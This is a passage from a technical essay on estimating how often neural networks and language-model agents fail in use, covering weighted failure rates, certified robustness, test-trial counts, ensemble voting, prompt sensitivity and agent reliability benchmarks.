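The same argument applies to every method that estimates accuracy from unlabelled data. Suppose a network classifies every picture in a set of cats and dogs correctly. If the correct labels were swapped, its accuracy would fall from 100 per cent to zero. The network and the pictures would not change, so neither would any estimate calculated from them alone. An estimate can be right in both cases only if it uses some information about the correct labels.

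In practice the information often comes from an assumption. One method uses a network's average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy, which assumes that the two match. For the Air Force's missile detector, this would have given an estimate of 90 per cent, when the actual accuracy was about 25 per cent. Another method is to train several copies and count how often they disagree. This assumes that they seldom make the same mistake, which would be false of the copies that all rely on grass.

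The rewired classifier is contrived, and checking it on a few training examples would expose it, but that check requires labels. The localised generalisation error model includes such a check in the form of R, and Novak and colleagues included one by keeping only networks with near-perfect training accuracy. *Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks* (2020) also estimates a network's test loss from its sensitivity and its loss on labelled training data. Karlapalem's proposal is more plausible when sensitivity is combined with training error. Training error shows whether the network has learned the examples, and sensitivity suggests how well that learning will carry over to similar inputs.

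Even then, it is simpler to label some new inputs and count the mistakes. If a network's true error rate is 10 per cent, a random sample of 400 labelled pictures will usually give an estimate within 3 percentage points of that rate. This method requires no assumptions about bias or the scale of the scores, and it would immediately expose the rewired classifier. Sensitivity is more attractive where labels are expensive, for instance because a specialist has to examine every scan. An engineer with dozens of candidate networks could use it to decide which few are worth the specialist's time.

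## Can sensitivity be turned into a probability of failure in use?

Sensitivity measures how far a network's output moves, but people who rely on the network want to know how often it will be wrong. To estimate that from sensitivity, an engineer also needs to know how close the network is to changing its answer, whether that answer was right, and how often each kind of input occurs.

The earlier example of a single unit with the score 4x₁ − 2x₂ shows how to turn sensitivity into a rate of changed answers. Suppose the unit answers "yes" whenever its score is above zero. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each input typically change the score by about 0.45. If the errors follow a bell curve, they flip the answer about 1.3 per cent of the time when the score is 1, but only about once in 100 billion times when it is 3. A flip is a failure only if the original answer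 was right, because otherwise it corrects a mistake.

These rates apply to one input at a time. For a failure rate in use, the engineer divides the possible inputs into regions, multiplies each region's failure rate λᵢ by its share pᵢ of the operating distribution, and adds up the results:

λ = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + p₃λ₃ + …

This extends the earlier calculation for ordinary and perturbed images to any number of regions. The table applies it to a road-sign reader under two assumptions about the weather.

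| Conditions | Failure rate | Share of images | Failures per 10,000 images | Share if fog is more common | Failures per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.001 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.88 | 8.8 |
| Rain | 0.02 | 0.09 | 18 | 0.09 | 18 |
| Heavy fog | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.03 | 150 |
| Total | | | 77 | | 177 |

If 1 per cent of images are foggy, the total failure rate is 0.0077, and foggy images account for 65 per cent of the failures. If 3 per cent are foggy, the same network's failure rate is 0.0177, more than twice as high. A sample of 100 logged images would often not be enough to tell which share is right.

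*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another. A user could expect 87 per cent accuracy if nine in ten of their tasks resembled the easier test and the rest resembled the harder one, but only 59 per cent if nine in ten resembled the harder test.

Counting a system's weaknesses cannot replace this weighting. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once every 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning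 to neural networks. They warn that testers are likely to waste effort on adversarial examples that almost never occur in use, and propose searching for those that users are relatively likely to encounter.

### Adding up small cells

A method that carries out the whole calculation appears in Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. It divides the space of inputs into cells so small that, ideally, every input in a cell has the same correct label. The separation between classes that Yang and colleagues measured makes this plausible. The method then works as follows:

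1. Estimate each cell's share of the operating distribution by smoothing out the collected data points, so that cells near many points get a large share.
2. Give each cell the label of the data points inside it. If a cell is empty, use the label that the network itself gives most often there. If a cell contains points with different labels, count everything in it as a failure.
3. Run the network on random inputs from the cell and count how often its answer differs from the cell's label.
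4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its share and add up the results.

The researchers tried the method on a Siemens Mobility classification challenge whose data are points in a square, and on two artificial data sets of the same kind. They also adapted it to handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Data | Test error | Average failure rate of the cells | Weighted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
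| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST digits | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the Siemens challenge, the weighted rate is higher than the plain average because the classes meet near the middle of the square, where data points are most common. For the digits, the weighted rate is much lower than the plain average, which suggests that the most common cells are among the safer ones.

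The method assumes that the data represent the operating distribution, so the test error and the weighted rate should estimate the same quantity. Yet the test error is almost four times as high as the weighted rate in the Siemens challenge, and almost ten times as high for the sparse artificial data. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the robustness of these networks. Another likely cause is the rule for empty cells. If a network gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, the rule treats that answer as correct and counts no failures. Sparse data leave more cells empty, and the gap is smallest for the dense data.

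The method's margin of error accounts for chance in the sampling but not for wrong labels. For the Siemens challenge, the upper limit is 0.4899 per cent with 97.5 per cent confidence, barely above the estimate of 0.4891 per cent.

For the photographs, however, the weighted rate is higher than the test error. The method adds random noise to each picture, up to a size that depends on how far apart the classes are. Real cameras may produce much less noise, and ordinary test photographs already contain some. In his later article, Zhao warns against counting such variation twice and notes that a small change in the pixels doesn't guarantee that the task has stayed the same.

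The number of cells is another obstacle. The square needed 62,500 cells, but splitting the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture in half would produce 2³⁰⁷² cells. The researchers therefore used a second network to compress the pictures to 16 numbers and tested only the 23,000 cells with the largest shares. At 6.74 seconds per cell, testing these one at a time would still take 43 hours. The researchers gave no confidence limit for either set of pictures.

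### Very rare failures

Random sampling works badly when failures within a region are rare. If one input in 33 million fails, a tester would need about 33 million samples to see a single failure. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use a technique called adaptive multi-level splitting, which approaches failure in stages:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs from the region and measure how close each comes to failure, for instance by how far the correct label's score is ahead.
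2. Keep the tenth that come closest. A random input has a probability of about 0.1 of coming this close.
3. Copy the remaining inputs until there are 10,000 again, then move each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it back across the cut-off.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the inputs fail, then multiply the shares from all the stages.

If seven stages each keep a tenth of the inputs and 30 per cent of the final set fail, the estimate is 0.1⁷ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 33 million.

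The researchers tested multi-level splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had written 500 requirements for the network, and exact mathematical checks had shown that it could violate 172 of them. Multi-level splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Ordinary sampling took about three minutes per requirement and missed eight of the rarest violations, even with 10 billion samples. Multi-level splitting also worked on an image network with about two million weights, and its estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling wherever failures were common enough for both methods to measure.

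An engineer learns more from a failure rate of this kind than from the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Two networks could each have their nearest failure at a distance of 0.1, but random noise of that size might make one fail once in ten times and the other once in a billion. Dong, Huang and colleagues make a similar objection in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) to measures that average the nearest distance over many pictures, because the average still describes worst cases and so can't be converted into a probability of failure.

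Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is less suitable when an attacker chooses the inputs. The attacker needs only one failure, however unlikely it is to occur by chance. In their experiments with handwritten digits, the researchers treated any probability below about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ as zero.

### What a certified radius guarantees

A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change within a certain distance, the certified radius, alters the network's answer for a particular input. Unlike a failed attack, it rules out every attack within that radius. In 2018, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published a method that calculates a set of outputs containing everything the network could produce for inputs within the radius. If every output in the set has the same top label, the input gets a certificate. If not, the network may still be robust for that input, because the set also contains outputs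 the network would never produce.

Suppose a network labels 950 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, and 800 of those 950 have certificates for a radius of 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker can change each pixel by no more than 0.1, the network will get between 5 and 20 per cent of the 1,000 pictures wrong. New pictures from the same source should give similar figures, apart from chance. The 20 per cent limit is valuable because it also holds for attacks invented later.

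The certificate guarantees nothing beyond its radius. A person could still recognise a picture darkened by 0.15 throughout, but that change is outside the radius, as are most rotations and any switch to a different sensor. Training a network to be robust within the radius may not make it safer against larger changes. Webb and colleagues followed a digit-reading network during training with Wong and Kolter's method for radii up to 0.1. The network became more robust to random changes of up to 0.2, but its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 started to fall after about 20 passes through the data.

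A certificate also shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is right. To turn certificates into a failure rate in use, the engineer needs labelled examples to measure the share of inputs whose answers are both correct and certified. The engineer also needs to know how often inputs in use change by more than the certified radius.

### Are networks accurate enough for safety standards?

Engineers who certify aircraft and cars work with much lower failure rates than researchers who study image networks. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares the two using safety integrity levels, which are classes of requirements that correspond roughly to tolerable failure rates. The levels in the general industrial standard range from one failure in 10 uses to one in 10,000 for equipment used only occasionally, and are defined per hour for equipment in constant use.

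The best image classifiers of 2020 failed more than once in 100 uses. They met only the least demanding target for occasional use and none of the targets set per hour of operation. A system that processes ten images per second handles 36,000 per hour, so it would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail only once in 1,000 hours, the least demanding target in aviation. Lohn concluded that reliability was a more immediate problem for AI than testing, because networks missed the targets even on familiar kinds of input.

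He also disputed that networks are brittle, meaning that they work well within certain bounds and break down outside them. He altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise and darkening, each at ten strengths, and tested five networks. Accuracy usually fell gradually, but the shape of the decline depended on the network and the alteration, which makes it hard to predict without a test. Two networks were comparatively stable when he changed the brightness, and two others when he added noise. Many small patches over a picture lowered accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area.

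A network's average accuracy can decline smoothly even if every individual failure is sudden, for example if each of 1,000 pictures flips to a wrong label at a different noise level. Lohn's alterations were also random or uniform, so his results are weak evidence about changes that an attacker chooses.

The accuracy targets are strictest if every wrong label counts as a dangerous failure. A car that brakes only when several images give the same result could tolerate an occasional wrong label. Lohn accepts that a system can be safer than its parts, and that certification procedures have long accommodated people, who do worse than networks on ImageNet.

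Dong and colleagues start with an acceptable failure rate for the whole system. They list the hazards, trace the combinations of faults that could cause each one, and derive a target failure rate for the network. Suppose an underwater robot is allowed to collide with something on one mission in 10,000, and a collision requires both the image network and an independent sonar alarm to fail. If the alarm fails on one mission in 100, the network can also fail on one in 100, which is far easier to achieve than one in 10,000.

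Lohn's accuracy figures are six years old, but a good test score is still not enough to support a safety claim. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that average benchmark accuracy measures a system's capability but does not establish its reliability. Even a perfect score may support only a weak claim if it comes from too few trials.

### How many trials without a failure?

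If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, it gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough failure-free trials to make this probability 5 per cent or less, which is about 3/p trials. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 requires 299 trials, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000. If the system fails once during testing, the second claim requires about 474,000 trials.

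To have a good chance of passing, the system must also be much more reliable than the claim requires. A system that fails on average once in 100,000 trials has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300,000 without a failure, while one that fails on average once in a million has a 74 per cent chance.

The table applies the same calculation to the hourly targets in Lohn's paper, again counting every wrong label as a failure.

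| Target | Wrong labels allowed at ten images per second | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in 1,000 hours (lowest in aviation) | 1 in 36 million | 125 days |
| One in a million hours (lowest for cars) | 1 in 36 billion | 342 years |
| One in a billion hours (highest in aviation) | 1 in 36 trillion | 342,000 years |

Many copies of a system can share the testing, but according to Zhao, the calculation assumes that the trials are independent, come from the operating distribution and use an unchanged system, and that testers recognise every failure. Ten images taken within a second are nearly identical, so they are not independent trials. If inputs come in groups of ten that always succeed or fail together, 300,000 trials count as only 30,000 independent ones, and support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. Replacing the network with a new version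 can make the earlier results irrelevant.

A small experiment shows how much independence between trials matters. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on reading chemical hazard codes from official web pages. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs. If these were independent trials, they would support a failure rate below 3.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the runs covered only nine substances, ten times each. If every run on a substance has the same result, there were only nine independent trials, which support a failure rate below 28 per cent at the same confidence.

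The engineer can use sensitivity measurements to decide which conditions to test most. With 1,000 random images, the sign reader's estimated failure rate of 0.0077 has a standard error of 0.0028, and only about ten of the images show heavy fog. If the engineer instead tests about 620 clear, 270 rainy and 110 foggy images, and weights the results by how often each condition occurs in use, the standard error falls to 0.0015. Random testing would need more than three times as many images to match that. But if fog makes up 3 per cent of images in use and the engineer assumes 1 per cent, the estimate will be off by 0.01, about seven times the smaller standard error.

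Evidence of robustness might also reduce the number of trials needed by giving the assessor a justified belief about the system before testing. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is no more than one in a million. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the rate has a 90 per cent chance of being exactly one in a million and a 10 per cent chance of being just above 1 in 100,000. By Bayes' rule, about 83,000 failure-free trials would then make her 95 per cent sure that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses this kind of worst-case reasoning for classifiers that can give false alarms or miss something. It finds the least support that any of a range of starting beliefs gives to a claim.

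Zhao and colleagues intend their cell method to provide such a starting belief. The saving depends on how sound that belief is, and their results for sparse data show that an estimate based on robustness can be far too optimistic.

### From components to a system

In his note's discussion of combining modules, Karlapalem writes that the least competent component limits what the whole system can achieve. This is true of a chain in which every part must work, but such a chain can be even less reliable than its weakest part. If a system needs five components and each works 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five work at the same time only 0.99⁵ = 95.1 per cent of the time.

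The result depends on how the failures overlap, which the components' individual failure rates do not show. The system works 99 per cent of the time if all five components fail on the same inputs, and 95 per cent of the time if no two ever fail together.

A system can even fail when no component seems to be at fault. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The search program found a genuine document, the model reported its contents accurately, and the technician did as instructed. Testing each step separately might not reveal the problem, because no step included checking the date.

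Small errors can also grow as they pass from one component to another. Suppose a car measures its distance to an obstacle as 50 metres and, a tenth of a second later, as 48.5 metres. A second component divides the difference by the time and calculates that the obstacle is approaching at 15 metres per second. If the later measurement is half a metre too low, an error of 1 per cent, the calculated speed is 20 metres per second, which is 33 per cent too high.

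For small errors, the sensitivities of components in a chain multiply. If each of five components doubles any error it receives, the final error is 32 times the original, although each component seems only mildly sensitive. A later component can also stop an error from spreading. A program that brakes whenever the estimated speed is above 10 metres per second makes the same decision if a true speed of 15 is estimated as 20. But if the true speed were 9, overestimating it by 5 would make the car brake unnecessarily.

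The layers of a neural network form a similar chain, and engineers can study it by damaging one layer at a time, a method known as fault injection. In *RAPID-DNN*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) used it to imitate hardware faults that flip a stored bit between 0 and 1. In each layer, they selected weights or unit outputs at random with a fixed probability, flipped one bit in each, ran the network and recorded how much accuracy it lost.

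The effect of flipping a bit depends heavily on the bit's position. In a common format that stores whole numbers in eight bits, flipping the last bit of 5 gives 4, but flipping the first bit, which determines the sign, gives −123. The effect also depends on the layer, because later layers may amplify or absorb the fault.

Debnath and colleagues used the measurements to decide which processor should run each layer of five image networks. In their main test with injected faults, their plan kept accuracy an average of 9.81 percentage points higher than a plan that ignored faults, but the networks took 2.38 per cent longer to run and used 3.34 per cent more energy.

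Sensitivity measurements give a failure rate only after engineers weight each one by how often the fault occurs. A fault that lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points but occurs in one run out of a million adds about one mistake per two million runs. A fault that lowers accuracy by 1 point but occurs in one run out of 1,000 adds 20 times as many. In fault-injection experiments, researchers choose how often faults occur, so engineers have to get the real frequency from the hardware.

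### When several networks vote

The remedies that Johnson and Bullock propose for fragility would make a system better than its weakest component. One of them is to combine several networks with different structures and let them vote. Suppose three networks are each right 90 per cent of the time and fail independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

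But three identical networks always agree, so their vote is right only 90 per cent of the time. Johnson and Bullock write that training three networks of the same type from different starting weights cannot greatly improve the quality of decisions, and that the networks should ideally fail in uncorrelated ways.

Most real cases lie between the two extremes. Tunctürk and colleagues model this by assuming that a fraction of a network's failures have a common cause that makes all the networks fail at once, while the rest are independent. The table shows the results of their formula for the three networks.

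| Share of failures with a common cause | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97.2% |
| 20% | 96.1% |
| 50% | 94.2% |
| 100% | 90.0% |

Networks that fail independently on ordinary pictures may still fail together under attack. In Nakkiran's tests, standard attacks on one network usually fooled another, so adding similar networks would provide little protection. Pan and colleagues report that agents built on the same language model also tend to fail together.

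Anything the networks share also limits the benefit. If all three depend on one camera that gives an unusable picture 5 per cent of the time, the vote can be right at most 95 per cent of the time, and here it would be right 92.3 per cent of the time. A vote-counting program that failed as often as the camera would have the same effect.

Voting can also be worse than relying on the best network. Tunctürk and colleagues had three language models read the hazard codes and kept each code that a majority reported. The table gives the number of failed runs and the estimated failure rate if four in five substances have more than one hazard code. The ranges come from different starting assumptions and do not include sampling error.

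| System | Failed runs | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | | 3.6–6.2% |
| Majority vote, from its own results | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single models, so it protected well against the weakest model. But it did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini, because two weaker models that make the same mistake can outvote a better one. The vote failed only once, after a connection error removed one model's answer and left two. If the counting program failed 5 per cent of the time, the calculated failure rate would rise to between 8.3 and 10.8 per cent, close to that of Gemini-2.5-Flash alone.

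Nine substances are too few to show whether voting is worthwhile in general. Johnson and Bullock suggest giving the networks different weights, which would help if the engineer knew which network was best. But if one network is best on every kind of input, the safest weighting uses only that network.

### Second looks and confident mistakes

Johnson and Bullock also propose a supervising program that gathers more data when a network's confidence is low, for example by switching on another sensor or moving a camera. The extra data must contain something new, because the same picture would produce the same answer.

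The benefit of giving low-confidence answers a second look depends on how many of the mistakes have low confidence. Suppose a network makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers, and a second look corrects 80 per cent of the mistakes that receive one. If 70 of the mistakes have low confidence, the second look corrects 56 and leaves 44. If only five do, it corrects four and leaves 96.

The Air Force's missile detector and KataGo were both confident while failing, as networks often are on adversarial examples. The second look may therefore not happen exactly when someone is trying to deceive the system.

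Johnson and Bullock suggest a further check that might catch some of these errors. After the network labels an input, the system compares the input with typical inputs that correctly received the same label in the past. An overhead image of missiles might match the oblique training images poorly, even if the detector is confident. Xie and colleagues propose a similar check, which reconstructs a picture from the network's answer. Such a check is less likely to help if it depends on the same fragile features as the original answer.

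A system that detects its own uncertainty still needs a safe action to take. Johnson and Bullock say a system that is not fragile will withhold action when it cannot resolve its uncertainty. Lohn points out that this is not always possible. A car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger and must either swerve or stay on course. For such a system, withholding an answer can be as harmful as giving a wrong one, so the engineer has to count both in the failure rate.

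Their remaining remedy is to let the system learn from the consequences of its decisions, as the shopkeeper did after the bank rejected his customer's bills. This can work for mistakes that are frequent, minor and easy to recognise. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses would need on average 100,000 uses before it had a failure to learn from, and if that failure is a fatal crash, people die before the system can learn from it.

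## What do perturbation tests show about language models and agents?

A tester can brighten a photograph by 1%, but can't make a similarly small change to a sentence. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a list of numbers. Researchers can calculate the derivative of the model's output with respect to those numbers, but slightly changing the numbers for "cancel" usually produces a list that matches no token. The derivative therefore describes the effect of changes that nobody can make by typing.

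The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how large a change is. "End my plan" shares only one word with "cancel my subscription" but means the same thing, while adding "don't" to either request reverses its meaning. Testers therefore treat a change as small if it preserves the meaning, which a person or another model has to judge. They usually paraphrase the prompt or alter its format, then check whether the answer changes. *POSIX* (2024), an index of prompt sensitivity, also measures how much the probability of the same response varies between wordings. This is the closest equivalent to measuring how far a classifier's score moves when its label stays the same.

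An agent is a language model run by a program that lets it take a series of actions, such as searching the web or changing a database. Besides perturbing the agent's prompt, testers can make its tools fail or return data in a new format. They also need to repeat tasks without changing anything, because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

Much of this variation is deliberate, since models usually draw each token at random according to its probability. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes a model always choose the most likely token, but the results can still vary. Computers round their sums, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can depend on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

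### Is prompt sensitivity a fault of the model or of the scoring?

Early tests made language models look extremely fragile. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and others reported that changing only a prompt's format, such as its spacing and separators, shifted the accuracy of the model LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that labelling the options in a multiple-choice test with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

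Hua and colleagues suspected the scoring was largely to blame. In a multiple-choice test, the usual scoring program compares the probabilities the model gives to the options as the next piece of text, rather than reading an answer the model has written. Suppose the correct answer is B, and a model is about to write "The answer is B". It gives "The" a probability of 0.99, "A" 0.004 and "B" 0.003, so the program records its answer as A and marks it wrong. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the same model might give "B" a probability of 0.9 and get the point, even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

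To test this, they gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. They then had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compare each written answer with the correct one. The table shows results for four models that they scored both ways. Ranking agreement is the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if every template ranks the four models in the same order.

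| | Usual scoring | Scoring by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy, ARC-Challenge | 28 points | 0.5 points |
| Ranking agreement, ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Ranking agreement, OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Ranking agreement, GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With the usual scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 per cent. The paper gives a range of 17 points for the other method, but probably means 1.7, since a standard deviation of 0.5 points over 12 templates limits the range to about 2.5 points.

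Scoring doesn't require a language model. On one set of mathematics problems, the usual scoring program could match equivalent expressions, and ranking agreement was 0.96 with either method. Crude scoring caused most of the apparent fragility on ARC-Challenge, but on GPQA Diamond, a much harder test, ranking agreement was still only 0.50.

Hua and colleagues also asked people to check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73 per cent of the questions, the answers were either right under every template or wrong under every template. This share ranged from 52 per cent on GPQA Diamond to 88 per cent on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. For about a quarter of the questions, then, whether the answer was right depended on the template, though Hua and colleagues take the results as evidence that templates make little difference.

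Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right under each of two prompt templates, but five of its correct answers occur only under the first template and five others only under the second. Whether it answers those ten questions correctly then depends on the template. Someone comparing models by accuracy would hardly notice this, even though it affects users who ask one of those questions.

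Agreement under all 12 templates is also a strict requirement. If every question had a 2.6 per cent chance of an unusual result under each template, independently of the others, only about 73 per cent of questions would have the same result under all 12. The human check is therefore consistent with each rewording having a small effect.

Using a language model as the judge raises another doubt, because judges are sensitive to wording too. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, paraphrased the judge's instructions while keeping the judged material the same. They tested five models on 12 data sets, with an original prompt and four paraphrases for each kind of judgement.

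The paper measures agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance. For example, two judges who each approve 90 per cent of answers at random will agree on 82 per cent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, that is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so kappa is 0.5. Repeating the same prompt gave a kappa of 0.89, but paraphrasing it reduced the average to 0.40 according to the paper's table, or 0.24 according to its text. Human annotators who received the same paraphrases had a kappa of 0.80.

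Randomness can disturb a language model judge about as much as rewording the prompt. When Subasic and colleagues repeated identical prompts at a temperature of 0.7, agreement between runs had a kappa of 0.39. As *JudgeSense* (2026) points out, disagreement after a rewording mixes sensitivity to the wording with the judge's own noise, so testers have to measure the noise separately.

Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the question. One prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", and its paraphrase asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". For a difficult but intelligible response, the right answer is yes to the first question and perhaps no to the second. Annotators rated the paraphrases as equivalent, but the average score was 76 out of 100. The human kappa of 0.80 suggests that differences in meaning explain only part of the models' disagreement.

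These results weaken the argument of Hua and colleagues less than they seem to. Their judge had the correct answer and only needed to decide whether the model's answer matched it. Subasic and colleagues found that judges were more consistent on such concrete tasks, with an average kappa of 0.47 for correctness and 0.69 for whether an answer followed from the evidence, compared with 0.26 to 0.39 for the quality of a dialogue. Hua and colleagues also got nearly the same accuracies on ARC-Challenge with a different judge, and human checks agreed closely with the judge's verdicts, but the team did not paraphrase the judge's instructions.

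The largest early estimates of prompt sensitivity are therefore weak evidence of how often current models change a correct answer to a wrong one. Better scoring reduces the measured sensitivity but doesn't eliminate it, and what remains is mostly in individual answers. Testing stability under paraphrase can't replace checking correctness, because *JudgeSense* gives a perfect score of 1.0 to a judge that is wrong about every item in the same way under both wordings.

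### Fifteen models, five runs and five paraphrases

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed results for agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and average the first three to get an overall score. Engineers define reliability as the probability of working without failure. The paper does not use that definition because nobody has yet settled the distribution of conditions an agent will operate in or what counts as a failure.

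The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. A program checks whether the final answer matches the correct one. In τ-bench, the agent handles customers' requests to an airline and succeeds if it leaves the booking database in the right state. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

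| Test | What changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing | Five runs of each task |
| Paraphrase | The request | Five versions of each, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments |
| Environment | The format of data and tools | New field names, date formats and layouts |
| Faults | The tools' behaviour | Timeouts, server errors and incomplete data, with a probability of 0.2 per call |

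For the last three tests, they calculate a robustness ratio, which is the agent's accuracy after the change divided by its ordinary accuracy. They cap the ratio at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better after the change. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent has the same ratio, 0.75, as one whose accuracy falls from 20 to 15 per cent, even though the first agent's failure rate doubles from 20 to 40 per cent and the second's rises only from 80 to 85 per cent.

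Repetition measures whether an agent succeeds or fails every time. If p is the share of runs in which it completes a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

The agent's overall consistency of outcome is its average score across all tasks. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, like a classifier that labels every picture "cat". An agent that succeeds at random half the time would score only 0.04 on most tasks, but its average would be about 0.2 because it would score higher on tasks where successes and failures were less evenly split, such as those with four or five successes.

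An earlier version of the formula gave zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree. According to the researchers' website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the formula overestimated the variance by a factor of 5/4. Subtracting 5/4 from 1 gave a negative score, which the program then raised to zero. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the final paper uses the corrected formula.

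Predictability measures how closely the agent's confidence in its own work matches its results. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how likely it was to have succeeded and squared the difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). They then averaged the squares and subtracted the average from 1. An agent that is always 90 per cent confident but succeeds half the time scores 0.59.

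### What improved and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy rose rapidly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They suggest that agents may find it easier to be consistent on τ-bench because it offers fewer possible actions, while an agent searching the web can go wrong in many more ways.

The agents coped well with faults. In Princeton's table, 12 of the 15 kept at least 95 per cent of their accuracy. But the test was milder than a fault probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test program follows each fault with up to three attempts to make the call succeed, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent sees an error only if all three attempts fail, which happens in

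0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1 per cent

of calls. In a task with ten calls, it would encounter at least one error about 19 per cent of the time. If the experiments followed this procedure, the high scores show that agents can handle occasional errors, but reveal little about a tool that fails one time in five.

Paraphrases separated the models more clearly, with robustness ratios from 0.76 to 0.96. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost much more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think that a misreading does more harm on GAIA because it can send the agent on an entirely different search. Scoring may be another reason. GAIA requires an exact match apart from some differences in formatting, so a reworded question could also lead the agent to word a correct answer in a way that the scoring program rejects. This is less likely on τ-bench, where the program checks the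 state of a database.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. Weak models can also be consistent because they keep failing. The settings may have contributed too. The researchers could set the temperature to zero for ordinary models but had to leave reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on their default settings.

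The table gives five of the 15 agents on Princeton's website, from the most to the least accurate.

| Accuracy | Consistency of outcome | Robustness to faults | Robustness to paraphrase | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 71.1% | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 27.6% | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

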